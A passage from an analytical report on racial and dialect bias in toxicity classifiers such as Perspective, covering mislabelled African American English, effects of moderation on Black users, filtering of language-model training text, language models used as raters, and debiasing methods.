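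Reclaimed slurs seem to be a bigger problem than ordinary swearing. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite the original HateCheck results, in which four systems classified harmless swearing almost perfectly but only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs correctly. Sentences like "That's a great fucking idea" are common enough in any English training data for a classifier to learn that they are friendly, but friendly uses of a racial slur are much rarer outside the community that has reclaimed it.

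Vocabulary therefore explains a good part of the gap, and spelling probably explains some of it, but the role of grammar is still unclear. The part due to vocabulary also matters, because "his ass" for "him" is part of AAE, and a flag on a harmless tweet is a false positive whether a verb or a swear word triggered it. Separating these causes is mainly useful for deciding what to fix.

### Crude estimates and different topics

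Random mistakes in the dialect estimate would make bias look smaller rather than create it. Suppose a classifier flags 30% of AAE tweets and 10% of others, and the estimate puts a quarter of each set in the wrong group. A researcher would then measure rates of 25% and 15%, a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 20.

Some of the mistakes are systematic. Blodgett and colleagues found disguised swear words, such as "bxtch", among the spellings most typical of Black-aligned language. A tweet can therefore count as AAE partly because it contains swearing, and an 80% cut-off will select for such tweets. Davidson and colleagues concede that this may have enlarged their ratios. The survey of Twitter users avoids the problem, since participants reported their own race, and it still gave a ratio of 1.5. That ratio probably reflects how these classifiers treat Black users in general better than the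 ratios above 2 do, but it isn't a better guide to how they treat AAE.

Neither method rules out differences in what people write about. Resende and colleagues tried to hold meaning constant by pairing sentences with similar content but very different scores. In the interviews, the sentence with the worse score had more dictionary expressions in 187 of 243 pairs and fewer in 30. In YouTube film reviews, it had more in 272 of 568 pairs and fewer in 209. These counts combine results from the toxicity tools and three sentiment-analysis programs, and they depend on the same doubtful list of expressions. Longer sentences also tend to contain more of these expressions. Xu and colleagues used matched tweets, which are a cleaner control, but they measured word prediction, not false positives.

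### How scarcity and wrong labels raise the score

No published study appears to have counted the AAE in Jigsaw's comments, but it is probably scarce. Even on Twitter, users who mostly wrote in Black-aligned language posted only 830,000 (1.4%) of the 59.2 million tweets that Blodgett and colleagues collected. The same share of the Civil Comments training data would be about 25,000 comments. The real number is likely lower, because people tend to write more formally under a news article. The Wikipedia discussion pages probably contain even less AAE.

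Ghimire attributes toxic-bert's high scores for African American English (AAE) to its scarcity in the training data, and suggests that the model links uncommon language with other uncommon things, such as profanity. Rarity alone wouldn't have this effect, because nothing in training would lead a classifier to give a high weight to a word it has never seen. Scarcity raises the score when abusive comments by people who don't write in AAE share its features.

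In this invented example, 990 training comments by people who don't write AAE contain the word "ain't", and 30% of these are toxic because people often switch to informal English to insult someone. All the AAE comments with "ain't" are harmless. The table shows the share of all comments with the word that are labeled toxic, which is the score a simple classifier would learn for it.

| AAE comments with "ain't" | Raters label all of them correctly | Raters wrongly call half of them toxic |
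|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.7% | 30.2% |
| 1,000 | 14.9% | 40.1% |

If the dataset has only ten AAE comments, raters' mistakes on them barely change the result. "I ain't bothering nobody" gets a toxicity score of about 30% because of the other comments in the dataset. With 1,000 AAE comments, their labels matter a great deal. Better labels would therefore do little for a dataset with almost no AAE, and adding AAE comments would make the scores worse if raters misjudged them.

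Wrong labels can also cause a disproportionate number of model errors. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) note in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that models tend to amplify this kind of bias. In the last cell of the table, a threshold of 0.4 would flag every comment, although raters called only 40.1% of them toxic.

Xu and colleagues attribute the bias both to raters who misread African American English (AAE) and to the many toxic comments aimed at minorities. Sabadin and colleagues argue that a lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most data. This argument isn't very convincing, since a huge English dataset can still contain hardly any AAE. The experiment that told raters about dialect is better evidence that raters mislabel AAE, but it used tweets, and Jigsaw's raters worked from a different form.

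Hartmann and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't tell whether the cause in Perspective is the raters, their instructions or the texts they saw, because Jigsaw never published enough about its private training data. The public Civil Comments data is easier to check. A researcher could search it for phrases like those on Harris and colleagues' list, count the matches, and ask AAE speakers to review the ones raters had called toxic.

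## What happens to speakers when the scores are used

A high toxicity score affects a commenter only when a website acts on it. The site may delete the comment, delay it or ignore the score, so a gap in scores between two groups doesn't directly measure the gap in harm.

### One biased score, several outcomes

Dixon and colleagues imagine a classifier that scores comments containing "gay" above a site's threshold whether or not they are toxic. If the site deletes everything above the threshold, people will struggle to discuss gay subjects there. If moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" appear sooner, which is unfair to people who write about other subjects. If moderators group comments for review but publish them all together, the bias may not affect any author.

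The second outcome depends on moderators reading every comment. A busy site is more likely to publish low-scoring comments immediately and hold only the high-scoring ones, which would delay the flagged comments.

| What the site does | Effect on a harmless comment with too high a score |
|---|---|
| Deletes high-scoring comments | Nobody reads it |
| Holds high-scoring comments for a moderator | It appears late, perhaps after the discussion has ended |
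| Reviews all comments, highest scores first | It appears earlier than other comments |
| Shows low-scoring comments at the top | It stays online, but few people see it |
| Warns the author before posting | The author can post it anyway, reword it or give up |

At the false positive rates from CivilComments-WILDS, a site that deletes flagged comments would lose 278 of every 1,000 harmless comments about Black people and 74 of every 1,000 about Christians. If a moderator checked the flags and restored nine in ten of the harmless comments, the site would lose about 28 and 7. The ratio would stay the same, but the gap would shrink from 204 comments per 1,000 to about 20. This assumes that the moderator restores both kinds of comment equally often, which a moderator who shares the raters' habits might not do.

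A mistaken warning harms the author least. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, shows users a notice when a draft contains phrases that may break its rule against discrimination. According to Vice's *Nextdoor Knows Its Users Are Racist*, the notice doesn't stop anyone from posting. Still, a person who sees it every time they describe a racist incident may stop describing them. The notice illustrates how such warnings work and is not an example of Perspective in use.

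Platforms may also choose penalties unequally. Hendrix (2021), in *New report finds asymmetry in social media moderation favors dominant groups*, summarises a Brennan Center report on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The Brennan Center found that marginalised groups often faced mass takedowns, while more powerful people got warning labels or temporarily lost advertising income. Two posts with the same score could therefore receive different penalties, and a fairer classifier wouldn't correct that difference.

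Outsiders can seldom tell whether a post was removed because of its toxicity score. As *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) points out, platforms rarely disclose who their moderators are or how they weigh human judgements within automated systems. Most of the evidence about the effects on speakers therefore comes from surveys and experiments, which usually don't identify the software involved.

### Removals that Black users report

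Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, asked 909 American adults whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with". Among Black participants, 16% said they had lost an account, compared with 10% of white participants.

After adjustment for politics, age, gender and other characteristics, Black participants' odds of losing an account were 2.5 times those of white participants (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.2). The raw percentages give a ratio of 1.7. The adjusted figure is probably higher because conservatives and transgender people also lost accounts unusually often, and both groups were less common among the Black participants than in the rest of the sample.

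Black participants had 1.4 times the odds of having content removed, but the interval runs from 0.99 to 2.06, so the difference could be due to chance. The survey is therefore better evidence about lost accounts than about removed content.

All of this is self-reported, and the question covers only removals that people disputed. If Black users trust platforms less and dispute more of their removals, they would report more removals even if platforms removed everyone's posts equally often.

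In a second survey, people described the posts they had lost. Haimson and colleagues analysed answers from 207 people who were Black, transgender or conservative and had lost a post or an account. Thirteen described losing posts about racism or racial justice, and 11 of them were Black. One believed Facebook had removed an anti-racist post as hate speech because it mentioned white people negatively. Another had a post about the murder of George Floyd removed, also as hate speech. A woman had put thought into a Tumblr post on Black Lives Matter and said its removal "stung".

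These 11 people were among 100 Black participants, so most of the group had lost posts on other subjects. The researchers judged from the participants' descriptions alone that the posts about racism either followed the sites' rules or fell into a grey area.

Facebook accounted for almost half of the content removals in the second survey, followed by Twitter and Instagram. In 68% of cases, participants thought the platform itself had removed the content, and in about 23% they thought a volunteer moderator had. No evidence links these removals to Perspective or to models trained on Jigsaw's data.

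Haimson and colleagues also cite a press report that does concern software. In 2019 Facebook researchers found that a proposed automated system for Instagram was 50% more likely to disable the accounts of Black users than those of white users. According to the report, their superiors stopped the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias. This fits the survey's finding on lost accounts, but the system was again Facebook's, not Jigsaw's.

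### Posts about experiences of racism

Someone who reports being the target of a racist insult usually has to mention race and may repeat the insult. Either can raise the comment's toxicity score.

*People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* (2024) tested this on posts from a neighbourhood social network. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which users described being targets of racism. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Won't you be my neighbor?* (2023), compared such posts with accounts of bad experiences unrelated to race. Software flagged the posts about racism more often, so an unhappy tone can't be the whole explanation. Quoted slurs could be part of the reason.

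The network's users also flagged these posts disproportionately, so switching off the software would not end the problem. If a company trained new software on its users' reports, that software would learn to flag the same posts disproportionately. Moderators, who have more authority than ordinary users, can also treat posts unequally. Vice reported that volunteer moderators on Nextdoor at one point regularly removed posts supporting the Black Lives Matter protests.

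The harm extends beyond the people whose posts are suppressed. In a follow-up experiment, *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* found that witnessing such suppression gave Black Americans a worse view of the community and their place in it. Lee also found that onlookers felt more alienated from the platform. These results are stronger evidence of harm than a gap in scores because they are based on people's reactions.

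The 2024 study describes the five algorithms as coming from major online platforms. Its overall result is evidence about automated moderation in general and can't be attributed to Perspective.

Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 85 words. If someone opened a post by quoting an insult and then explained what happened, the score would depend mostly on the insult. The paper also cites evidence that classifiers label counterspeech (replies that oppose hate) as hateful.

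### Filtering the text that language models learn from

Developers have used toxicity scores to choose training text for language models. They score each document in a large collection, discard those above a threshold and train the model on the rest. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training text.

Such a filter can remove a far larger share of AAE than of the collection as a whole. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) worked with C4, a collection of web pages in which AAE makes up only 0.07% of documents. Discarding documents that Perspective scored above 0.1 removed 43% of the collection. If it removed 70% of the AAE documents (an invented figure), the model would be trained on only 30% of them, and AAE's share of the collection would fall from 0.07% to about 0.04%.

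Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained one model on the full collection and others on filtered versions, then compared their loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next piece of text. The model trained on unfiltered text already had a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on white-aligned tweets, so its perplexity was about twice as high on AAE. Filtering raised the loss on both, but more on AAE. Some of that larger increase may come simply from having less training text, since a rare variety has few examples to begin with.

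Filtering also affected standard English text about race. On Wikipedia sentences about people of different ethnic backgrounds, loss rose more for marginalised groups than for European Americans. The filter created a new disadvantage for Hispanic Americans, because loss rose most on sentences about them, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

Welbl and colleagues then gave the models tweets in each dialect to continue. They scored the results with Perspective and separately asked people to judge them.

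| Measure | Model | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one of 25 continuations scores above 0.5 on Perspective | Unfiltered | 72% | 59% |
| | Strictest filter | 22% | 14% |
| Average human toxicity rating, from 0 to 1 | Unfiltered | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| | Strictest filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective gave both models' text higher toxicity scores after AAE prompts. The human raters found almost no difference. They judged only 100 samples in each setting, so they could have missed a modest gap, but their ratings do not support the large gap in Perspective's scores.

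Stricter filtering eventually stops being useful. After the strongest interventions, human raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. In the model with the strictest filter, 30% of continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer who kept trying to lower the scores would increasingly remove harmless mentions of identity.

Hartmann and colleagues describe how using Perspective both to filter training text and to evaluate the resulting model can hide Perspective's errors. If Perspective wrongly scores AAE as toxic, filtering by its scores removes AAE from the training text. The model then writes less AAE, so its output gets lower toxicity scores and the developer sees an improvement. Their review found 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models. Rescoring with a later version of Perspective changed the ranking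 of the 37 models in HELM, a widely used set of tests.

### Filtering what a language model writes

A developer can also leave the training text unchanged and filter the model's output, for example by generating several answers and keeping the least toxic. Welbl and colleagues did this with a BERT classifier trained on the vote fractions in Civil Comments. The model's loss rose by only about 0.1 on sentences about each ethnic group and gender they tested.

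But loss is a poor test of this kind of filter. If the filter lets every text through with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a text of n tokens (words or parts of words) can rise by at most

−ln(ε) ÷ n

for each token. Suppose that a filter blocks 99% of all texts about female actors. For a text of 100 tokens, ε is 0.01 and the loss rises by at most 0.046 per token. The filter could almost erase the subject from the model's output while the usual measure barely moved. A large gap in loss is evidence of bias, but a small one isn't evidence of fairness.

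Xu and colleagues, whose perplexity results showed the damage to AAE, also ran a better test, in which crowd workers read and compared text from GPT-2 before and after detoxification with Civil Comments. The models continued 50 half-finished tweets in AAE and 50 in standard English. All four detoxification methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations of AAE tweets were worse in topic, fluency and style than those of standard English tweets. With one method, workers preferred the detoxified model's text for staying on topic only half as often when the tweet was in AAE as when it was in standard English. Given an AAE tweet about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, that model continued with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

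Performance also worsened on tweets that mentioned a minority identity, where another of the methods multiplied perplexity by 4.3, compared with 2.1 on harmless standard English tweets.

Xu and colleagues argue that AAE speakers would have to switch to standard English to be understood by such a system, and that this would mark their own variety as bad English. The prediction is reasonable, but the experiment tested text, not users. Both this study and Welbl's are from 2021 and used models that are tiny by current standards. They show that a biased score can damage a language model's handling of a dialect, but the size of the effect may be quite different today.

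### Distorted findings in social research

Social scientists have used Perspective to measure how hostile online discussions are. Hartmann and colleagues counted 50 papers that do this. If Perspective's errors depend on what people write about, some of the conclusions in those papers will too.

For a base rate *b*, a classifier that catches a share *c* of toxic comments and has a false positive rate *f* flags this share of all comments:

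b × c + (1 − b) × f

In CivilComments-WILDS, 31.5% of comments about Black people and 9.4% of comments about Christians are labeled toxic, a gap of 22 percentage points. A researcher who relied on the classifiers' flags instead of the labels would get 44% and 13%, a gap of 31 points.

If the classifiers had made errors at the same rates in both groups, catching 75% of toxic comments and wrongly flagging 14% of harmless ones, the measured gap would have shrunk to 13 points instead of growing to 31. Researchers often assume that measurement error only weakens a result. A researcher who made the usual correction for these average error rates would divide the 31 points by 0.61 (0.75 − 0.14) and report a gap of 51 points, more than twice the real one.

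In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) compared Perspective's scores with raters' labels for the 448,000 Civil Comments that have identity ratings. They treated the labels as correct. By that standard, Perspective classified 92% of the comments correctly, but its errors had a correlation of 0.121 with mentions of race. TeBlunthuis and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to wrongly flag comments that mention race.

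They then ran the same statistical analyses with each set of labels. With Perspective's labels, comments with more likes appeared slightly less likely to be toxic, but this relationship disappeared with the raters' labels. In another analysis, the raters' labels showed a direct relationship between likes and mentions of race that Perspective's errors obscured. A researcher using Perspective could therefore have reported the first relationship and missed the second.

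The paper's race variable records whether a comment mentions a race, although its name, "identity disclosure", suggests that commenters were revealing their own. In the code on the Community Data Science Collective site, the variable covers any comment in which at least half of the identity raters saw a reference to a racial group, including white people.

The code also casts doubt on two of the paper's figures. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.79 for Perspective, but if 11% of comments are toxic and 8% of Perspective's labels are wrong, F1 can't be much above 0.74. The code's F1 function returns its result before the final division, and correcting this gives about 0.63. The code calculates errors by subtracting Perspective's label from the raters' label, so a wrong flag counts as −1. If the correlation of 0.121 came directly from this calculation, Perspective would have tended to miss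 toxic comments about race, which is the opposite of the paper's interpretation. TeBlunthuis and colleagues may have reversed the sign before publication. Errors in either direction can distort the analyses, but the study is weaker evidence of false positives than it first appears.

Few researchers guard against this problem. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used trained classifiers to sort text. While 85% reported measures of accuracy, only 19% stated that misclassified texts might affect the results, and one study corrected for the errors. The team proposes a correction that uses a sample labelled by people to estimate how the errors vary with the other variables. In simulations it worked even when errors depended on the subject being studied. It can't remove the raters' bias, though, because it treats their labels as the truth.

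Even if researchers corrected Perspective's scores for racial bias, the scores might not measure what they intend to study. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of Congress in which Perspective's best F1 score against human judgements of incivility was 0.33.

### Language models as moderators and raters

With Perspective closing, researchers and websites are turning to general-purpose language models. These models can follow written instructions and use context, so they might avoid Perspective's errors, but they can also make new ones.

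In the October 2026 study of Civil Comments, Yue asked Claude Haiku 5.5 the question the original raters had answered. Haiku called 22% of the 1.25 million comments toxic, while a majority of raters called 7.6% toxic. Much of the difference came from the word "you". Haiku flagged 12% of non-toxic comments that didn't contain the word and 51% of those that used it at least four times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

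This error changes conclusions about how people argue. Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often, so Haiku's labels show toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the raters' labels show it falling by 0.12 points. Correcting for Haiku's average error rates makes the false rise more than twice as steep, for the same reason the correction failed in the race example. All seven language models that Yue tested flagged comments containing "you" too often.

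Yue examines forms of address and the structure of conversations, not race or dialect. The error could still matter to people who discuss racism, because anyone who answers a racist commenter directly is likely to write "you". Yue is releasing the models' labels, and many of the comments have identity ratings, so researchers could compare Haiku's false positives on comments that do and don't mention Black people without new labelling.

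A 2025 audit did look at race, but only that of the groups targeted by hate speech. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the Annenberg School for Communication gave identical hateful content to seven systems: Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and the general models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Some systems flagged content that others accepted, and the disagreements were larger for some demographic groups than for others. The two Mistral systems gave the highest scores, while GPT-4o and Perspective gave more moderate ones, according to PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals*.

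High scores for hateful content are correct, so these results mainly concern how well the systems protect users from it. How well a Black user is protected from the same insult could depend on which system a site had bought. The results don't show which system would wrongly flag a harmless comment about race. The HateCheck sentences that Wang and Song gave to four newer models are more informative on that question, and the gaps there were mostly small.

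Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages, using pairs of harmful and harmless sentences that look alike. In 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system told the sentences apart less well than a native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between languages grew. The same could happen with dialects, but the study's evidence on AAE comes from earlier research on older classifiers.

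Sabadin and colleagues add that making a system less sensitive so that it flags fewer harmless posts in a dialect also leaves its speakers less protected from abuse.

The most direct evidence on AAE and language models comes from outside moderation. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* (2024) describes a *Nature* study by Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King, which found hidden prejudice against AAE speakers in models that had seemed to be becoming less racist, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model with that prejudice might well rate a harmless AAE comment more harshly, but the study didn't test moderation, and developers have since replaced the models it used.

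## Attempts to remove the bias

Jigsaw first added more harmless text that names the affected groups to the classifier's training data. Other researchers have changed how much each comment counts in training, kept the classifier from using certain words or dialect, or corrected the labels. Several of these methods reduce errors on comments that mention a group. For African American English (AAE), correcting the labels has worked best so far, but that result comes only from a test on tweets.

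### Adding harmless sentences

Dixon and colleagues added passages from Wikipedia articles for each identity term that was unusually common in toxic Wikipedia comments. They added enough that the share of texts containing the term that were toxic matched the average for the whole collection. They balanced long and short comments separately because toxic comments tend to be short. They assumed that encyclopaedia text is non-toxic, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were. The 4,620 added passages increased the training data by 3.6% and needed almost no new rating.

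As a control, they trained other networks with 4,620 randomly chosen passages to check whether article text alone made the difference. They trained each version ten times.

| Measure | Original data | Random passages added | Chosen passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on Wikipedia comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Summed gaps in false positive rate | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
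| Summed gaps in share of toxic sentences missed | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

A term's gap is the difference between the error rate on template sentences containing that term and the rate on all template sentences. The sum of these gaps for false positive rate fell by 29%, with almost no loss of accuracy on real comments. The sum started at 74, which is too large for one network because no gap can exceed 1 and there are only about 50 terms, so it presumably covers all ten training runs. If so, the average gap fell from about 15 percentage points to 10 or 11, and most of the unevenness remained.

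Adding only harmless text that names certain groups could teach a classifier to label attacks on those groups as harmless. The last row of the table is mildly reassuring, but it shows how unevenly the networks missed toxic sentences, not how many they missed. The toxic templates, such as "I hate all" plus a group's name, are also much easier to recognise than most real attacks.

### Perspective before and after retraining

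Jigsaw used the same technique on Perspective, and Borkan and colleagues compared the original model with a later version. On comments under 100 characters, the later version did better for most groups on most measures. The original model gave harmless short comments about gay or lesbian people almost the same range of scores as toxic ones. Retraining lowered the scores of the harmless comments, but some bias remained.

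The change was much smaller across comments of all lengths. Jigsaw had added most of the new text among short comments, where the imbalance was worst, and the benefit doesn't seem to have extended to longer ones.

Scores for comments about Black people and Asian people did not improve, even among short comments. Jigsaw had added no harmless text for either group. Any other changes to Perspective between the versions would probably have affected these two groups too, so they serve as a rough control. The improvement for other groups therefore probably came from the added text.

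Jigsaw had little reason, based on the Wikipedia data, to add text about Black people. Bringing "gay" down to the average toxicity rate would take about 3,200 harmless passages, compared with about 130 for "black", based on the frequencies that Dixon and colleagues published. Yet comments about Black people were among those with the strongest skew in the audit of Perspective, so counting a word in the training data can miss a serious problem. Dixon and colleagues mention "white" and "black" as words that future methods should handle better.

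Civil Comments would need far more added text. To bring the toxic share of comments about Black people in the WILDS test set down to 11.4%, the average for comments with identity ratings, Jigsaw would have to add about 8,600 harmless comments to the 3,335 already there. Encyclopaedia passages might not help much, because a classifier could learn that formal prose about Black people is harmless and still flag arguments about the police.

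### Giving each group equal weight

A developer can make some comments count more than others instead of collecting more text. This method, called **reweighting**, multiplies each comment's training penalty by a chosen weight.

In the invented example of 2,000 comments, 20% of the comments about the group and 8% of the others were toxic. Suppose a developer weights the comments so that 14% of each set counts as toxic, the average for all 2,000. Comments without a known insult then score 7.5% whether or not they mention the group, so the group's name no longer helps to predict toxicity. At a 10% threshold, the comments about the group lose all their wrong flags, but also half of their correct ones.

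Many methods also give toxic and harmless comments equal total weight. In the example, comments without a known insult would then score 33% in both sets, although only 11% of them are toxic in one set and 4% in the other. A site that kept its 10% threshold would flag every harmless comment. The scores no longer estimate the chance that a comment is toxic, so the site has to recalibrate them or choose a new threshold.

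Group DRO adjusts the weights during training, giving more weight to whichever group currently has the highest average penalty. Last-layer retraining needs less computation because it keeps most of an already trained network fixed and retrains only the final layer, which turns the network's internal description of a comment into a score. This method is based on the assumption that the network has already learned to recognise hostility but relies too heavily on identity terms at the last step.

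Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why retraining only the last layer sometimes works even without a balanced set of comments. They varied the smaller groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the larger ones, in the original training data and in the comments used for retraining. Retraining gave significant gains only when the retraining comments were better balanced than the original data. In Civil Comments, retraining the last layer on a balanced set did about as well as training the whole network on one, so the benefit comes from the balance rather than the two-stage procedure.

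*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the newest results for the 16 groups in CivilComments-WILDS.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.6% | 92.1% |
| Last-layer retraining with identity labels from the training data | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 68.7% | 89.8% |
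| Group DRO | 69.0% | 89.9% |
| Optimal transport reweighting | 71.0% | 89.9% |
| LEIA, a 2026 method | 72.9% | 90.9% |

Last-layer retraining did not help here, possibly because it reused comments the network had already learned. UNMASK's version, which balances word patterns instead of identity labels, reached about 72%.

Under ordinary training, the groups with the lowest accuracy are sets of toxic comments, so a model can raise its worst-group accuracy by flagging more comments of every kind. High worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model ignores identity when judging toxicity, although Shi and colleagues take it as a sign of this.

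The averages suggest that this happens. Group DRO's average accuracy is 2.2 points below that of ordinary training, which means about 2,900 more mistakes on a test set of 133,782 comments. If it also caught ten percentage points more of the toxic comments, or about 1,500, it must have wrongly flagged about 4,500 more harmless ones. Even with LEIA's 72.9%, up to 27.1% of harmless comments about Black people could be wrongly flagged, which is hardly better than the 27.8% in the benchmark's own results. The actual rate could be much lower, but the summary figures don't include it.

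Some studies also merge all the identities into one category. Hill and colleagues use a version of the benchmark with only four groups, based on whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity. Only about 6% of the identity mentions in the harmless test comments refer to Black people, so a classifier could do well on the merged group while still over-flagging comments about them.

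*Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) bears more directly on race because it uses only comments that mention an ethnicity. It reports that its reweighting method had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness of the methods it compared. But it assigns each comment only to the ethnicity with the highest rating, so a comment about both Black and white people counts under only one group.

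### Hiding identity words

Other words can stand in for a deleted group name, so Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022, *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*) tried to remove those words too. They measured how much more often each word appears alongside an identity term than expected by chance, masked the words with the strongest links, and trained BERT on the masked Wikipedia comments.

| Words masked in training | Average false positive rate, template sentences | Average false positive rate, real comments |
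|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| Identity terms only | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Random words | 7.7% | 4.9% |
| Identity terms and associated words | 1.8% | 1.7% |

Masking only the identity terms made almost no difference. Panda and colleagues suspect that this is because BERT was already trained to predict missing words from their neighbours, and so had linked identity terms with the words around them. Earlier work found that deleting the terms does help a network that starts without these associations.

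The unmodified BERT flagged every harmless template sentence containing "gay". When the associated words were also masked, the false positive rate fell to 38% according to the paper's text, or about 18% according to a chart caption. The paper also gives an accuracy of 83% on sentences with this word. If half of them are toxic, a false positive rate of 38% would limit accuracy to 81%, so the lower figure is more plausible. At that lower rate, however, the model would have missed about 16% of the toxic sentences containing "gay".

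On real comments, false positives fell, but average accuracy across the identity terms also fell slightly, from 90.7% to 89.8%, so the model must have missed more toxic comments. This is not surprising, since the words most closely associated with "gay" include several insults. For "african", they include "black", "Civil", "Obama" and "people", so masking could remove much of the content of an ordinary comment about civil rights.

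### Hiding dialect

No list of words covers a whole dialect, so Xia and colleagues tried to make a network ignore AAE without specifying which features to remove. Their method, **adversarial training**, uses an encoder that turns each tweet into a list of numbers. One classifier predicts toxicity from those numbers, while a second, the adversary, tries to guess the dialect. The adversary and the rest of the network train in turns. During its own turns, the rest of the network minimises

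α × error in predicting toxicity + (1 − α) × the adversary's distance from a 50–50 guess

Xia and colleagues set α at 0.05, which weights hiding dialect far more heavily than predicting toxicity. They used the Blodgett model's dialect estimates and trained separate networks on the Founta and Davidson tweets. The table gives false positive rates on AAE tweets, first with ordinary training and then with the adversary.

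| Training data | AAE tweets tested | Offensive or abusive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Founta | 20.9% → 17.7% | 3.2% → 2.6% |
| Founta | Blodgett | 16.4% → 14.3% | 5.0% → 4.5% |
| Davidson | Davidson | 38.3% → 42.6% | 0.7% → 2.1% |
| Davidson | Blodgett | 23.7% → 24.3% | 0.3% → 0.8% |

Overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point on each dataset. False positives fell modestly on the Founta tweets and did not fall on the Davidson tweets.

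Xia and colleagues attribute the Davidson result to a shortage of harmless examples. Raters had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the test set toxic, which left only 49 on which a false positive was possible, so a 4.3-point rise in the false positive rate is about two tweets. But the rates also rose on the much larger Blodgett sample of 20,000 tweets, so the small test set can't be the whole explanation. Dialect and toxicity labels nearly coincide in the Davidson data, so a network can hardly discard dialect information and still predict toxicity.

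Even with the Founta tweets, the method didn't fully hide the dialect. The adversary's accuracy fell by at most about ten points, and lowering it further made the network much worse at detecting toxicity. Xia and colleagues also report false positives only for AAE tweets, so the Founta figures don't show whether the gap between dialects narrowed. The network may have become more lenient towards all tweets.

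### Correcting the labels

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* used 86,000 of the Founta tweets to compare automatic debiasing methods with an attempt to correct raters' labels on tweets in African American English (AAE).

One automatic method trains the main classifier alongside a simple model that sees only the estimated dialect. The simple model accounts for whatever dialect alone can predict, so the main classifier gains less from learning it. The researchers then discard the simple model. Another method trains on only a third of the tweets, for example those on which a classifier had the least confidence in the given label. The researchers hope that these tweets don't fit the usual shortcuts.

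To correct the labels, the researchers gave GPT-3 four examples of AAE sentences translated into white-aligned English. GPT-3 then translated the AAE tweets that raters had called toxic. If a classifier labelled the translation harmless, the researchers relabelled the original as harmless too. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%.

| Training data or method | False positives, tweets naming a minority without a slur | False positives, AAE tweets | Flag rate for Black authors ÷ rate for white authors |
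|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.2% | 16.8% | 1.74 |
| Simple dialect model | – | 16.1% | 1.67 |
| Random third of tweets | 9.3% | 16.7% | 1.60 |
| Hardest third of tweets | 6.3% | 13.7% | 1.84 |
| Relabelled AAE tweets | – | 12.7% | 1.53 |

Training on only the hardest third of the examples cut false positives on identity mentions by almost 40%, but those on African American English by less than 20%. It also worsened the ratio between Black and white authors. A method can therefore reduce errors on comments about minorities without making the classifier fairer to Black authors.

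Relabelling did best on both measures of dialect and race, but the improvement for Black authors is uncertain. The flag rate for their tweets fell from 12.6% to 10.6%, a difference of about two dozen tweets if they wrote about a tenth of the 12,000 in the test set. Randomly discarding two thirds of the training data lowered the ratio between the two groups' flag rates almost as much, although it slightly raised both rates.

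The new labels also contain mistakes. Three of the researchers checked 50 of them and agreed with 84% on average. GPT-3's translations sometimes dropped a swear word as well as changing the dialect, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of grammar. The classifiers that judged the translations were trained on the original biased labels. The researchers warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice and recommend asking AAE speakers.

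The overall F1 score fell from 92.3 to 91.6, but that test still used the original labels. A classifier that correctly accepted a harmless AAE tweet would lose points if raters had called the tweet toxic, so some of the drop may reflect better classification.

### Choosing whose votes count

Correcting labels still leaves each comment with a single label. A model can instead predict how each rater would vote, and a site can choose which raters to include in a simulated panel.

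All five African American raters called the crime-story comment toxic, and all five control raters called it harmless. If a model learned to reproduce those votes, a panel of ten with one African American member would accept the comment, while a panel with five would reject it under the majority rule. With an ordinary classifier, a similar choice is hidden in which raters happened to be hired. Here the site has to choose the panel openly and can choose different panels for different subjects.

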